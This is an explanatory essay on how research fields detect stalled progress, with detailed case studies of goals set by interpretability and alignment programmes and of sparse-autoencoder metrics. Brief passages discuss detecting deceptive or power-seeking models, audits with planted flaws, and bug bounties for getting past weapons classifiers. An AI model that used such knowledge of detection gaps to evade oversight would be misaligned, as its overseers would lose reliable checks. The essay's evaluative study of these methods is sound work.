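# How research fields notice they are not progressing toward their stated goal

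## What does it mean for a research field to miss its goal?

A research field's stated goal is what its members publicly say the work is for, such as developing a malaria vaccine or finding dangerous flaws in an artificial intelligence (AI) system before people rely on it. A field misses its goal when the work continues but the goal gets no closer. This can happen even when its members are careful and productive.

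The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* distinguishes what progress is from how people can recognise it. Progress is relative to a goal, so a highly skilled project can fail to make any, while a clumsier one can make some by luck. Some goals come with a routine test of whether anyone has reached or approached them. Where no such test exists, the entry points out, real and apparent progress can differ, and researchers can judge only by appearances.

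### Four conditions that look alike from a distance

A hypothetical field's stated goal is a blood test that finds a certain cancer while the tumour is still small enough to cut out (under one centimetre across).

The field might simply be slow. The smallest tumour the test can find might go from 4 centimetres to 3.8 in one year and to 3.6 in the next. The goal is still far off, but the field gets closer each year, and anyone can estimate how many years remain.

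In a stall, by contrast, results stop improving even by the field's own measures. The laboratories try new antibodies for five years, and every score stays the same.

Drift means that results improve by the field's own measures while the field gets no closer to its stated goal. Suppose the laboratories score each antibody by how tightly it binds to a protein that tumours release, and binding becomes ten times tighter in four years. Because small tumours release almost none of that protein, the new tests miss every small tumour that the old ones would have missed.

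In quiet replacement, researchers start working toward another goal without announcing it. For example, laboratories trying to develop a blood test for early detection of a disease might find hundreds of unknown proteins in their samples. After some years, they hire and promote people for cataloguing proteins, while their funding applications still open with early detection. The catalogue may be worth more than the blood test would have been, but the funders never got to choose it.

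Drift and replacement can overlap, but one way to tell them apart is by how researchers would respond to bad news. Researchers in a drifting field who learn that the test still misses small tumours will be dismayed and change their plans, whereas those in a field that has replaced its goal will carry on as before. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how a group can replace its goal without dishonesty. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people keep describing their values in the old words but take their criteria for daily decisions from a metric. An academic may sincerely say that the point of the work is truth and understanding, yet judge each article by its citations. For Nguyen, metrics become a problem when people stop checking whether they serve the richer goal. Someone who uses a step counter to get fit can avoid this by asking every few months whether it is helping.

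### Why drift is hard to see from inside

A stall shows up as a flat graph, and an outsider can detect replacement by comparing the field's funding applications with its hiring decisions. In a drifting field, the graphs that people look at every week go up, and so do the counts of papers and citations. These numbers are accurate, and a much-cited paper has moved other researchers, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, movement in the wrong direction is not progress. In its example, a traveller from Helsinki who wants to get as far from home as possible can measure success by distance from Helsinki. A traveller who wants to reach San Francisco needs to know the distance remaining, which can be worked out from the distance from Helsinki only if there is a single road. Comparing this year's score with last year's likewise measures how far a field has moved, rather than how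 far it still has to go.

Competition makes this worse. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, Braganza (2022) treats true and relevant research as the goal of science, and publication counts and journal prestige as its proxies. Proxies have to be available when decisions are made, so a hiring committee cannot consider whether a candidate's findings will later hold up. Braganza builds on a simulation by Smaldino and McElreath in which nobody deliberately games the proxies. Laboratories with more publications train more of the next generation, who copy their methods, and less rigorous methods take over because they yield more papers. Although this is only a simulation, and it assumes that cutting corners raises output, it shows that a field can drift from its goal without any cynical members, so looking for cynics is a poor way to detect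 drift. Noticing the drift does not always help either. Braganza calls it "lock-in" when a system keeps its proxies although many people inside it acknowledge the damage.

### The chain from daily work to the goal

Several links connect an ordinary working day with a stated goal, and it helps to have a name for each.

The internal measure is the one closest to lab work. It is a score that the method itself defines, such as how tightly an antibody binds, and it means little to people who do not work with antibodies. A downstream task is further from the lab. It is something that people outside the field want done and can describe without mentioning the method, such as telling the blood of patients with small tumours from the blood of healthy people. A result on such a task needs to be compared with a baseline, the simplest or cheapest existing way to do the same thing. If an ordinary ultrasound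 scan finds as many small tumours and costs less, patients have gained nothing from improvements to the blood test.

A stated goal such as "early detection" is too vague for a field to miss. A checkable goal specifies an object, a threshold, a date and a judge. For example, by 2032 the test will find nine in ten tumours under one centimetre, with at most one false alarm per hundred healthy people, in a trial run by a hospital with no stake in the result. Most of these elements are covered by the *Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions that DARPA, the American defence research agency, asks about every proposed programme. Proposers must state their objective without jargon, describe how the job is done today as a baseline, say how long the work will take, and name the mid-term and final "exams" that will check for success. The questions don't cover who judges the results, and a field that judges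 its own can appear to succeed for a long time without meeting its goal.

Any of these links can fail. The daily work may not improve the internal measure, in which case the lack of progress is easy to see. The measure may improve while the task gets no easier, as with the antibodies. The method may get better at the task but still perform worse than the baseline. Even a method that beats the baseline may bring the field no closer to its goal, for instance if the cancer has usually spread by the time anyone orders the test.

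Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by the company's team for understanding the insides of AI models, describes a similar chain but starts from the goal. The team begins with a theory of how research could help advanced AI turn out well and picks a stepping stone towards that, its "North Star". Then it chooses a "proxy task" that researchers can attempt on today's models. Most such proxy tasks are downstream tasks in the sense used here. The team judges a proxy task by asking in advance if success on it would change their minds about whether they were nearer the North Star. Binding tightness would fail this test once somebody had checked how much protein small tumours release.

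### Validity, and how a good score goes bad

Construct validity concerns whether a score measures what it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare AI models, and uses GSM8K as an example. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the right one. People then use the score to support a claim about reasoning. Reasoning can't be measured directly, as length can with a ruler, so each step from phenomenon to claim needs an argument. Suppose a benchmark takes its questions from an examination that forbids calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score will not predict how well a model handles harder numbers.

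Benchmarks are often published without an argument that they measure what they are meant to measure (construct validity). Twenty-nine reviewers working with Bean and colleagues read 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks rested on a widely agreed definition. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity. A benchmark without such evidence may still be good, but its users have no way to know whether it is.

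A valid score can also lose its validity. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people make it their target. This can happen without anyone cheating, as *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes. Researchers first find that a score tracks the quality they care about in existing systems. Other people then build new systems mainly to raise the score, but nobody has checked whether it also tracks quality in those systems.

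The amount of harm depends on the gap between measure and goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that which form applies depends on the tails of the discrepancy, meaning how often the measure is wrong by a huge amount. Suppose laboratories score a thousand antibodies and keep the one with the highest score. That antibody is probably good if scoring errors are always small, but if a few errors are enormous, its score is probably one of those errors. Searching harder for high scores then makes the laboratories more likely to pick an antibody whose score is badly wrong.

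The same effect can occur with downstream tasks. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that detects only a model's explicit statements that it should lie. It would score very well on a benchmark full of such statements but fail on a model that deceives strategically.

### What interpretability researchers handle

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a program that learns its internal settings from examples, so its developers do not know how it produces its outputs. As it processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Each unit that produces one of these numbers is a neuron.

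Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so trying to find out what each one stands for mostly fails. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions (particular mixtures of neurons) or units in the activations that each stand for one concept.

A toy network shows why mixtures might be needed. Suppose it reads short messages and has only two neurons in its middle layer, but three concepts matter: whether the message is in French, whether it is about cooking, and whether it is a question. The network can give each concept a direction in the plane, spaced evenly like three spokes:

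| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Question | −0.5 | −0.87 |

You read off a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's row and adding the results. A plain cooking message gives about 1 for cooking and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, so cooking is easy to identify. A French recipe adds two rows together and gives 0.5 for French, 0.5 for cooking and −1 for question, so French and cooking are fainter but can still be identified. A question in French about cooking adds all three rows, which cancel to zero, so no concept can be read off. The arrangement therefore works as long as few concepts occur at once. Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks do this on a vast scale, storing more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them.

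If that is right, researchers need to separate the overlapping features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the toy case, the dictionary would have three entries, and the SAE would convert the pair (−0.5, 0.87) into "entry two, strength 1" and then rebuild the pair from that. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active entries. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They read the messages that activate entry two most strongly, notice the recipes, and label the entry "cooking".

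To train a linear probe, a researcher chooses a concept, such as cooking, and labels a few hundred messages as being about it or not. The researcher then fits one weight per neuron so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Probes are easy to train, but they find only concepts that someone already thought to label. They also detect correlation, so a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

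Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations, or subtracting one, to change the model's behaviour. It tests whether a direction has an effect. For example, the cooking direction has an effect if adding it makes the model's replies turn to food.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out one job inside the network. To find one, researchers copy activations from one run into another, for example from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied activations carry information about the country.

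Interpretability research has the same chain from internal measures to a stated goal. One internal measure is how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations. One downstream task is flagging messages in which a user asks for help with a crime, and a baseline for that task is a linear probe or asking another model to read the message. The stated goal is to find dangerous flaws in AI models. Sharkey and colleagues say the highest standard for interpretability tools is a fair comparison with baselines on real-world tasks that nobody has cherry-picked, and they report that such comparisons remain relatively uncommon.

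### Research that owes nobody a destination

Some science has no checkable goal and does not need one. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress*, argues that science as a whole probably has no aims, and certainly no single aim, but that it still makes sense to debate whether it progresses. Bakshi, in *Aimless Progress*, describes progress as movement away from the present state of knowledge, which does not require a destination. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that a goal is rational only if it is reachable and people can tell when they have reached it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is too strict, because reasonable indicators of progress are enough to justify pursuing a goal.

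Research can be faulted for missing a goal only if someone used that goal to justify it. A researcher who wants to know how a network adds numbers, and says so, has not failed if no AI system becomes safer. But a team that sought money and staff for the same experiments by saying they would help catch deceptive models can be faulted if they don't help. Google DeepMind accepts that a North Star, or guiding goal, matters less to someone whose aim is scientific understanding, but still wants that person to make predictions that an experiment could refute. Mechanistic interpretability contains both kinds of work, often in the same laboratory. Sharkey and colleagues, whose review has authors from many of the field's main groups, write that the field "ultimately aims to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals", and they list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour first.

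## What goals did interpretability and alignment programmes set, and could those goals fail?

Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour as a goal of interpretability research. This is a good reason to fund the research, but nobody could ever show that the field had missed the goal as they word it. Their other goals include predicting how models will act in unseen situations and editing models' internals to suit people's needs. None of the goals has a threshold or a date, and they say only that the field has "considerable distance to cover" on most of them.

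A goal can fail only if it has an object, a threshold, a date and a judge. "Reliably" is not a threshold until someone attaches a number or a comparison to it. A company that assesses its own work counts as a judge, though a weak one.

### One word for several aims

This vagueness is older than language models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton found five different reasons for wanting interpretability: to trust a model, to find causes, to know whether a model will work in new conditions, to inform human decision-makers and to check that decisions are fair.

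A model can meet one of these aims without meeting another. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was correct in the data, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. The model is therefore reliable for forecasting deaths under current practice, but if hospitals used it to decide who gets urgent treatment, asthmatic patients would lose the care that kept them alive. Someone told only that the model is "interpretable" couldn't know whether it suits either use.

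Researchers also disagreed about what makes a model interpretable. Some meant transparency, which might require that a person can step through the whole calculation, that each part has a meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. Others meant after-the-fact explanations, which can be plausible but wrong. Lipton asked researchers to give a specific definition whenever they made a claim about interpretability, and to state an objective and show evidence of meeting it when they offered after-the-fact explanations. Eight years later, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) reported that researchers still did not agree on a definition.

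The lack of a threshold for success is partly excusable, because it is hard to set one for something the available scores don't measure. Lipton noticed that people ask for interpretability when those scores leave out something they care about. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls this incompleteness. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so people want to inspect its reasoning. But the field can still test whether its explanations help anyone, and Doshi-Velez and Kim described three levels at which to do so.

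In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of a model's explanations, and researchers count the errors, using explanations written by people as a baseline. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that lay people can do, such as reading an explanation and an input and predicting the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal property, such as how few parts an explanation has, as a proxy for the explanation's quality, and involves no people.

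Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that the claim should match the evaluation. A sparse autoencoder's accuracy in reconstructing activations is a functionally-grounded score, so on its own it supports no claim about finding dangerous flaws. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such scores when human experiments have validated the property being scored, or when a method "is not yet mature". The second exception has no time limit, so researchers who sincerely believe their methods are immature can use it indefinitely.

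### Reading a network like a compiled program

Mechanistic interpretability of language models began with a more definite picture of success. Programmers who have only the compiled version of a program, a long string of machine instructions, sometimes work backwards to source code that a person can read. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (December 2021) proposed doing something similar with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They wrote that, if this were possible, it might help explain current safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built.

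"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studied models with at most two layers and left out the MLP layers, which make up a large part of a normal transformer and had proved much harder to understand. GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96 layers. In the small models, the researchers found "induction heads", components that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. They acknowledged that they remained "a very long way" from fully reverse-engineering large models.

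The aim named something to recover, and the word "fully" hints at a threshold for success. The analogy also suggests a test, since a programmer who has recovered source code can compile it and check whether it behaves like the original.

An explanation of a neural network that passes such a test may not be the only one that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour can satisfy the field's strict causal criteria. These explanations can differ in the algorithm they describe or in where they locate it inside the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on new data. It also argues that researchers have yet to pose their questions as proper statistical problems, which would let them state what a method assumes and where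 it stops working. Until they do, a claim to have recovered a network's program is hard to refute.

One way to deal with having several valid explanations is to specify what the explanation is for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* acknowledges that having several matters less if the one in use lets people predict or control the model. Sharkey and colleagues specify a purpose when they define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal.

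A blogger has proposed a cheap version of such a test. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, went back to the motives of the 2021 paper after the company Goodfire reported that single neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. The post asks whether an explanation tells you more about what the model will do than simply reading the prompt does. It suggests trying this on strange inputs, such as gibberish or patterns the model has never met, because the original worry was about unexpected behaviour. Reading the prompt costs almost nothing, so it makes a good baseline, and beating it would be a modest first threshold for the 2021 aim. (Some researchers have since moved away from that aim, among them the Google DeepMind team whose change of course Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.)

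### "Most model problems" by 2027

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach, by 2027, the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

The essay also contains a prediction separate from the 2027 goal. Amodei would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035), researchers will be able to depend on interpretability to find out what is wrong with a model, however advanced it is. He calls this an "MRI for AI". This is his personal forecast for the field, and it could still come true if Anthropic missed its 2027 target. The company set that target amid worry that extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before the MRI is ready.

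It would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had reached its target of detecting most model problems by 2027, mainly because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Ten detected problems would be most of them if the model had twelve, but not if it had a hundred. Amodei partly specifies what should be detected, as he hopes for a "brain scan" that would find tendencies to lie, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), among other things. The date is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends.

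One solution is to plant problems in a model and see whether researchers can find them. Amodei describes an exercise in which a red team gave a model a flaw and multiple blue teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise covered one flaw in one model, but a larger version could test the goal.

Suppose an outside organisation trains forty models, twenty with one planted problem each and twenty with none, and gives them unlabelled to auditors using interpretability. Finding 14 of the 20 problems would not firmly show that their method catches most problems, because a method that catches only half would find 14 or more about 6% of the time, and 15 or more about 2% of the time. The clean models are needed because auditors who raised an alarm about every model would find all 20 problems. A second group of auditors should examine the same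 models only by talking to them. If this group finds just as many problems, interpretability can detect them but isn't necessary for doing so.

Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones. Amodei concedes that many experiments showing that models can lie rely on somewhat artificial training. A public list of serious problems that anyone finds in released models, noting whether interpretability researchers had flagged each one before release, would provide a second kind of evidence. These problems would be natural, but the list would omit any that nobody discovers, and well-hidden deception is especially likely to be among them. Because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, a good result on both would be convincing. If interpretability researchers caught fewer than half the problems on both, the goal would have failed on any ordinary reading.

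Some researchers doubt that a good result is likely. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, whose title contradicts part of the goal, argues among other things that the methods miss things and that progress is hard to measure. Anthropic's interpretability team now describes its techniques as "making it easier to detect unsafe behavior". That could be true at almost any detection rate, so it doesn't settle whether the 2027 goal will be met.

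### Two programmes that stopped early

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has produced a goal with more of the four parts. OpenAI created a team in July 2023 to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". The team would first build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, then use it to work on the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

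A footnote to the announcement also specified who would judge success. Solving the problem would include giving evidence and arguments that convince "the machine learning and safety community". That community has no procedure for deciding whether the problem is solved, but at least most of its members work outside OpenAI.

Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, added milestones in Daniel Filan's interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He said the team should have a good idea of which techniques could align the automated researcher by mid-2025, and should be mostly done building it by mid-2026. When Filan asked what would happen if the team missed its goal, Leike answered, "We have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal." He made an exception for the case where AI models were still too weak to do useful research, because the project would then take longer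 but the problem would also be less urgent.

Leike also had a target for interpretability. He said a "really cool result" would be to use it on a very large reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, and learn something nobody knew before, ideally that the reward model was encouraging some unwanted behaviour. Because a single discovery would be enough, this target is much easier to check than one about "most" problems, although reaching it would give little indication of how many other problems remain.

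OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months after the announcement and before any of the team's milestones came due. Sutskever and Leike left the same month. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), while Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never got close to the promised share and managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One source said nobody had ever specified what the 20% meant. It could have been 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. So even the promise of computing power, which looked like the most concrete part of the announcement, was hard to check.

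The team was disbanded before anyone could test whether it had met its research goal. In December 2023 it had published experiments on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, and some of this work continued elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described AI agents that outperformed human researchers on a closely related problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Those agents are a step towards the automated researcher Leike wanted.

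The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, gave up a goal that had far fewer of the four parts. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that people could align, which would not rely on the kind of machine learning used in today's systems. It kept most of this work private. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" but said it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed".

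Soares meant that neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the research to make it their main work. One reason was that they thought advanced AI might arrive before research at this pace could be useful. Soares could not say whether the slow progress was due to poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Intermediate goals with thresholds might have helped distinguish these causes.

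MIRI also reports that many of its researchers lived and worked together in small groups in the countryside that year, during the COVID-19 pandemic. They felt that they got feedback faster, put more effort into experiments that could settle a question, and changed direction more often. MIRI calls dropping the 2017 research the biggest of these changes. This is only MIRI's impression, but it suggests that a team can notice trouble without a formal test if its members keep asking one another what would change their minds.

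Outsiders were in a worse position. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020. Anyone deciding whether to donate after the 2019 report had little to go on except the phrase "steady progress", and depended on MIRI's leaders to speak up when they lost hope. The leaders did so bluntly, but donors can't count on leaders to do that.

### Two goals from one roadmap

Since February 2026 Anthropic has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates and a log of changes. The company hopes public goals will be a "forcing function" that gets its departments to work together. It also says it will try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it can't carry them out. On 19 October 2026 it removed two goals it had first published on the same day in February. Anthropic's *Previous goals* gives the original wording of both, so readers can compare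 what the company set out to do with what it reported.

The first goal was about red-teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic uses automatic filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways past them through a "bug bounty". By 1 January 2027, it aimed to have an internal method at least as good at finding ways past the classifiers as all the bounty participants combined. Anthropic would write a report assessing whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs. It was moderately confident of success.

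In October Anthropic declared the goal met. It had compared an automated system with the people who took part in its bounties between April and September, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 question-classifier pairs and equalled it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

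The result calls for some caution because Anthropic both ran the comparison and judged it, and a fuller account is still to come. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic reported a comparison only for biological ones. The 24 pairs reuse the same eight questions, so they are not 24 independent tests. Beating the best submission for each question is also not quite the same as outdoing everything that hundreds of people found together, and Anthropic used its own judgement to infer the second from the first. But anyone can make these objections, because Anthropic had said in February what it would compare. If the system had won only 9 of the 24 pairs, the company would have found it very hard to announce success.

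The second goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", had a target date of 1 October 2026. The constitution sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic would keep the public version up to date, check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, assess how Claude behaves, and thoroughly test its own arguments that Claude is safe.

The assessments had to include interpretability, and Anthropic wrote that it would aim to use interpretability so that "it produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had high confidence in the rest of the assessments but only moderate confidence in this part, and warned that the work on a new model might not be finished when the model came out. A July revision changed the rules for updating the public document but did not change the wording on interpretability.

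This wording sensibly uses behavioural methods as the baseline, since they take fewer resources, but it doesn't define how much extra signal would be "meaningful". When Anthropic retired the goal, it reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that evidence from it "is featured in all recent system cards", the reports it publishes about its models. That evidence may only have confirmed what researchers had already learned by talking to the model, and Anthropic's closing note doesn't specify whether it did more. The company could find out by having two teams assess the same models, giving only one team interpretability tools, and counting the problems that only the team with the tools finds.

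Anthropic openly acknowledged, on other parts of the goal, that it had not tested its safety arguments as extensively as it had intended. It also said that it had checked the training data but found nothing beyond what its existing reviews were already catching, so it stopped doing this routinely. Comparing a new method with a baseline and dropping it for adding nothing is how a checkable goal is supposed to work. But finding nothing could mean either that the data were clean or that the check was bad at spotting conflicts. Anthropic could tell which by planting a few conflicting documents and seeing whether the check found them.

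Anthropic said it was retiring the goal while it thought about "which goals are most effective for alignment". Of the roadmap's four areas (security, safeguards, alignment and policy), alignment is now the only one without a dated goal of its own, although a goal to monitor all internal AI development partly serves alignment too. The company still expects to be doing systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate research, which it thinks could happen as early as 2027.

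An attempt to get past a filter either works or it doesn't, and the bounty participants were a ready-made standard of comparison. Alignment has no measure as convenient, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic cared more about one goal than the other. But a programme's list of completed goals will therefore tend to favour problems that are easy to score, and people who judge the programme by that list may overestimate its progress.

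The table applies the four-part test to the goals described here.

| Goal | Set by | Object | Threshold | Date | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer transformers | Elhage and colleagues | Transformer language models | None | None | None |
| Monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour | Sharkey and colleagues | Partly clear | None | None | None |
| Detect most model problems | Amodei | Partly clear | "Most", of an unknown total | 2027 | None |
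| "MRI for AI" (a bet) | Amodei | Partly clear | None | 2030 to 2035 | None |
| Solve superintelligence alignment | OpenAI | "Core technical challenges" | Experts are convinced | Mid-2027 | Machine learning and safety community |
| Find new foundations for alignable AI | MIRI | Partly clear | None | None | Its own leaders |
| Outdo the bug bounty | Anthropic | Filters against chemical and biological weapons | At least as good as all participants together | 1 January 2027 | Anthropic |
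| Use interpretability in alignment assessments | Anthropic | Assessments of Claude | "Meaningful signal" beyond behavioural methods | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic |

Five of the eight goals have a date, but only the bug-bounty goal also has a threshold that two strangers would probably interpret the same way. Without such a threshold, people can still disagree at the deadline about whether the programme succeeded. Only OpenAI named an independent community to judge its success, and it never set up a way for that community to decide. By contrast, researchers who predict protein structures have long submitted their predictions to a blind test.

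## What did interpretability measure instead of its goal?

Interpretability researchers could not run a test like that. A laboratory can check a predicted protein shape by measuring the real one, but nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, so nobody could check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had found the right ones. Researchers instead scored SAEs on things they could calculate, and many of those scores kept improving from 2023 to 2025.

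### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activations for one token (a word or part of a word), called x, into a much longer list, z, which gives the strength of each dictionary entry. The decoder holds one direction for each entry. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many millions of tokens:

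‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, thousands of entries could be active at once and nobody could interpret the result. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction worse.

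Neither term measures whether the dictionary's entries match the network's concepts. Researchers hope that a sparse, accurate dictionary will contain the network's own features. The toy network described earlier, with directions for French, cooking and questions, shows how that can fail. A French recipe produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). If λ is 0.1, an SAE with separate entries for French and cooking rebuilds them perfectly with a penalty of 0.2. An SAE with a single entry for French recipes, pointing at (0.5, 0.87), also rebuilds them perfectly, with a penalty of only 0.1. If French recipes are common and the dictionary has room, training will favour the merged entry, although the network has no such feature.

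### Four kinds of score

Researchers mostly judged a finished SAE by four kinds of score. Each has a trivial way to do well.

| Score | What it measures | A useless way to do well |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | How many dictionary entries are active on an average token (fewer is better) | Activate almost nothing |
| Explained variance | 1 minus the reconstruction error, divided by the error from always guessing the average activations | Use the network's own neurons as the dictionary |
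| Loss recovered | How well the network still predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction | Use the network's own neurons as the dictionary |
| Automated rating | How well a language model can tell, from a short description, when a feature is active | Find features that each respond to a single word |

For example, an explained variance of 0.71 means that the error is 29% of what you would get by always guessing the average.

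The automated rating has two steps. In the version used in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), one language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description, such as "math expressions". A second model gets the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and guesses which ones do. The score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

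A description of a feature can score well and still be wrong. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier rating method gave a high score to a description covering every use of "stop", because it gave too little weight to false alarms. They warn that this problem gets worse as sparse autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

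### Competing on the frontier

The first two scores are only informative together. A researcher can train SAEs of the same design with different values of λ, then plot each one's reconstruction error against its number of active features. This curve is called the sparsity-reconstruction frontier. A new design beats an old one if its curve is lower, meaning less error for the same number of active features.

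This gave researchers a clear way to compete. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's Gated SAE as a Pareto improvement, meaning it was better on one axis without being worse on the other. The design was meant partly to reduce the side effects of the penalty, which makes an SAE understate how strong its features are. Gao and colleagues, of OpenAI's Superalignment team, removed the penalty altogether with their TopK design, which keeps the k strongest entries and sets the rest to zero. TopK beat the standard design on the frontier and performed about as well as the Gated SAE. Several more designs followed, including JumpReLU and BatchTopK.

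Gao and colleagues also explained why nobody should mistake the frontier for the goal. An endless dictionary with one entry for every state the network could be in would reconstruct each state perfectly with a single active entry, so no other design could beat it. But it would only list everything the network might do, and reading it would teach you nothing about how the network works.

They therefore tried other measures. One was whether a dictionary contained features people would expect, based on 61 yes-or-no tests on subjects such as sentiment and language. Another was whether removing one feature changed only a few of the model's predictions. Larger SAEs generally did better on these measures too, which is some evidence that progress on the frontier was meaningful.

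Later comparisons were less encouraging. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, responded to a field that had "primarily focused" on the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. It found that Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, were far better at keeping concepts separate but slightly worse at reconstruction, so anyone choosing designs by that trade-off alone would have rejected them. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reported that SAEs which preserved a model's text predictions about equally well differed markedly on several SAEBench tests. Subhash and Josh, in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, found that the newer designs' gains in reconstruction had not carried over to their practical task of classifying text.

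### What "95% recovered" means

Loss recovered seems closer to what people care about, because it concerns what the model can do rather than its activations. A language model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of about 14%, and 2.5 to about 8%.

To calculate the score, researchers run the model unchanged, then with the SAE's reconstruction in place of one layer's activations, and then with zeros in their place:

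loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

For example, a model might have a loss of 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the SAE inserted, and 12.0 with the activations zeroed. The SAE adds 0.5 to the loss, whereas zeroing adds 10, so the SAE has "recovered" 95% of the loss.

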